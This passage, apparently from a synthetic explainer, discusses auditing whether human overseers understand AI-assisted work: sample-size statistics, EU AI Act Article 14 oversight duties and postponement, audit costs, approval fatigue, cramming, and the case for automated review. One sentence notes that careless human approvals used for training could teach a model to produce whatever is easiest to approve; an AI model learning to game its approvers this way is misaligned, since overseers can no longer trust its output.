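| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits are therefore enough to detect a widespread problem but not a rarer one. If 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have only a 58% chance of finding at least one that does.

The formula also depends on how the auditors draw the sample. Suppose a company has 20 equally productive teams, of which five would fail every audit and 15 would pass every one. If the auditors draw 17 contributions from across the company, they are about 99% likely to find a failure. If they save time by picking two teams at random and auditing only those, the chance of picking at least one failing team is 1 − (15/20 × 14/19), or 45%, however many contributions they audit.

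Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose 25% of contributions come from teams that don't understand them, but auditors detect this only 60% of the time. Then *f* is 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17. Now suppose every team understands its work, but auditors wrongly fail 2% of contributions. They then have a 29% chance of failing at least one contribution in 17 audits. A single failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but by then the company has had to pause a release.

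Even a large sample leaves most approvals untested. If a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 50 of them would fail, 90 random audits would find about four or five of those failures. The audits could still influence the rest, because nobody knows beforehand which contributions the auditors will choose. Asking for written reasons on one verdict in ten lacks this advantage when evaluators can see which verdicts need more care.

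### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the relevant article, Article 14. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them to:

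- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- interrupt the system safely.

The law requires providers to make understanding possible for overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", but overseers don't have to show that they understand anything for their decisions to count. The article comes closest to requiring a comprehension check for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, two people with the necessary competence and training must each confirm it, though nobody has to test what they understand. There can be exceptions to the two-person rule for uses such as policing and border control.

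Article 14 does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, so the law is further from requiring a tested minimum level of knowledge.

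Langer and colleagues explain why compliance with Article 14 will be hard to test. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that an overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button, but not that the overseer learned anything. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and count how many bad outputs they catch and correct. This would give better evidence, but it is expensive, the results may not apply elsewhere, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the study whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding such a study if the results are unclear. A few transfer questions would be a cheaper intermediate step. For example, the overseer of a hiring system might have to say whether its score is informative for an applicant whose type of career was missing from the training data.

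### Costs and objections

Mandatory checks take time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their 22-audit pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's staff time. At their planned pace of two a week, 90 audits would occupy two auditors for 45 weeks. A check on one critique is much shorter, but at three minutes each, checks would take two hours a day for an evaluator who judges 40 critiques daily.

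Too many checks could also make people less careful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many AI actions in a row stop paying attention to what they approve. Lin and colleagues would reserve prompts for new, uncertain or high-stakes cases, because otherwise people give stock answers or find ways round the check.

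People may also learn to pass without understanding more. Short notice and unexpected questions make this harder, but a team can still cram by having an AI model explain a large body of code in an evening. Whether cramming matters depends on what the audit is for. If it is meant to check that the original approval was based on understanding, understanding acquired afterwards should not count. If it is meant to ensure that someone can step in when the system goes wrong, late understanding is useful as long as it lasts. The proposal serves both purposes, since auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work but lift the pause once the team understands it.

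How tempted people are to cheat depends on what happens to them if they fail. Bodkin and colleagues say that failing should not affect anyone's performance review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and employers may use the data for other purposes. Even if a company keeps failures out of performance reviews, everyone will probably know whose work held up a release. The company also has an interest in lenient auditors, which is a good reason not to let it choose them.

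Like teach-back, an oral examination can fail people who understand but explain badly. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disabilities and a second language, to give people time, and to summarise each answer back to the speaker. These precautions are sensible, but a generous summary, like a leading question, can supply a step the speaker left out. On a team, a more fluent colleague can answer instead, so having another way to answer matters more for an evaluator who works alone.

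Lumbroso would test the record of a decision instead of the person. Each important decision would come with a statement of what would have changed it. For the scan study, this might be "We would accept the 92% if each patient's scans were all in one set". Someone who sees only the record then predicts whether the decision would change under new circumstances. If an AI model made the decision, the tester can run the model again under those circumstances to check the prediction. This method doesn't require anyone to perform in front of an examiner, but a good record doesn't show that the person who approved the decision understood it.

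Bodkin and colleagues let different team members answer different questions because no one person can be expected to know everything about a large project. Auditors can then miss a flaw that depends on how two people's parts interact. On the scan team, one person may know that each patient supplied five scans, and another that the program split the data by scan. Each can answer every question about their own part without noticing that the two facts together inflate the score. Auditors therefore need to ask how the parts affect one another, which Bodkin and colleagues' marking scheme covers under "architecture and design".

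A more basic objection is that reliable automated checks matter more than human understanding. An AI reviewer can read everything, and a person with a shaky understanding may do worse by overruling a good critic than by trusting it. A mandatory check could also delay sound work just because nobody can explain it well enough. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until there is a strong safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe without that understanding. Lin and colleagues add that as AI errors become rarer, people get less practice at dealing with them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may use people's approvals to train models, so careless approval could teach a model to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

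These replies give good reasons not to rely on AI review alone, but they don't show that people who pass an audit would catch the errors AI review misses. The money for audits could instead pay for better automated checks, which would sometimes be a better use of it. A short program can confirm that no patient is in both the training and test sets more reliably than Rosa can. But it would also wrongly reject the voice-command app, which is supposed to work only for the owners whose recordings are in both sets. Someone has to understand why shared patients are a problem to know when to run the program.
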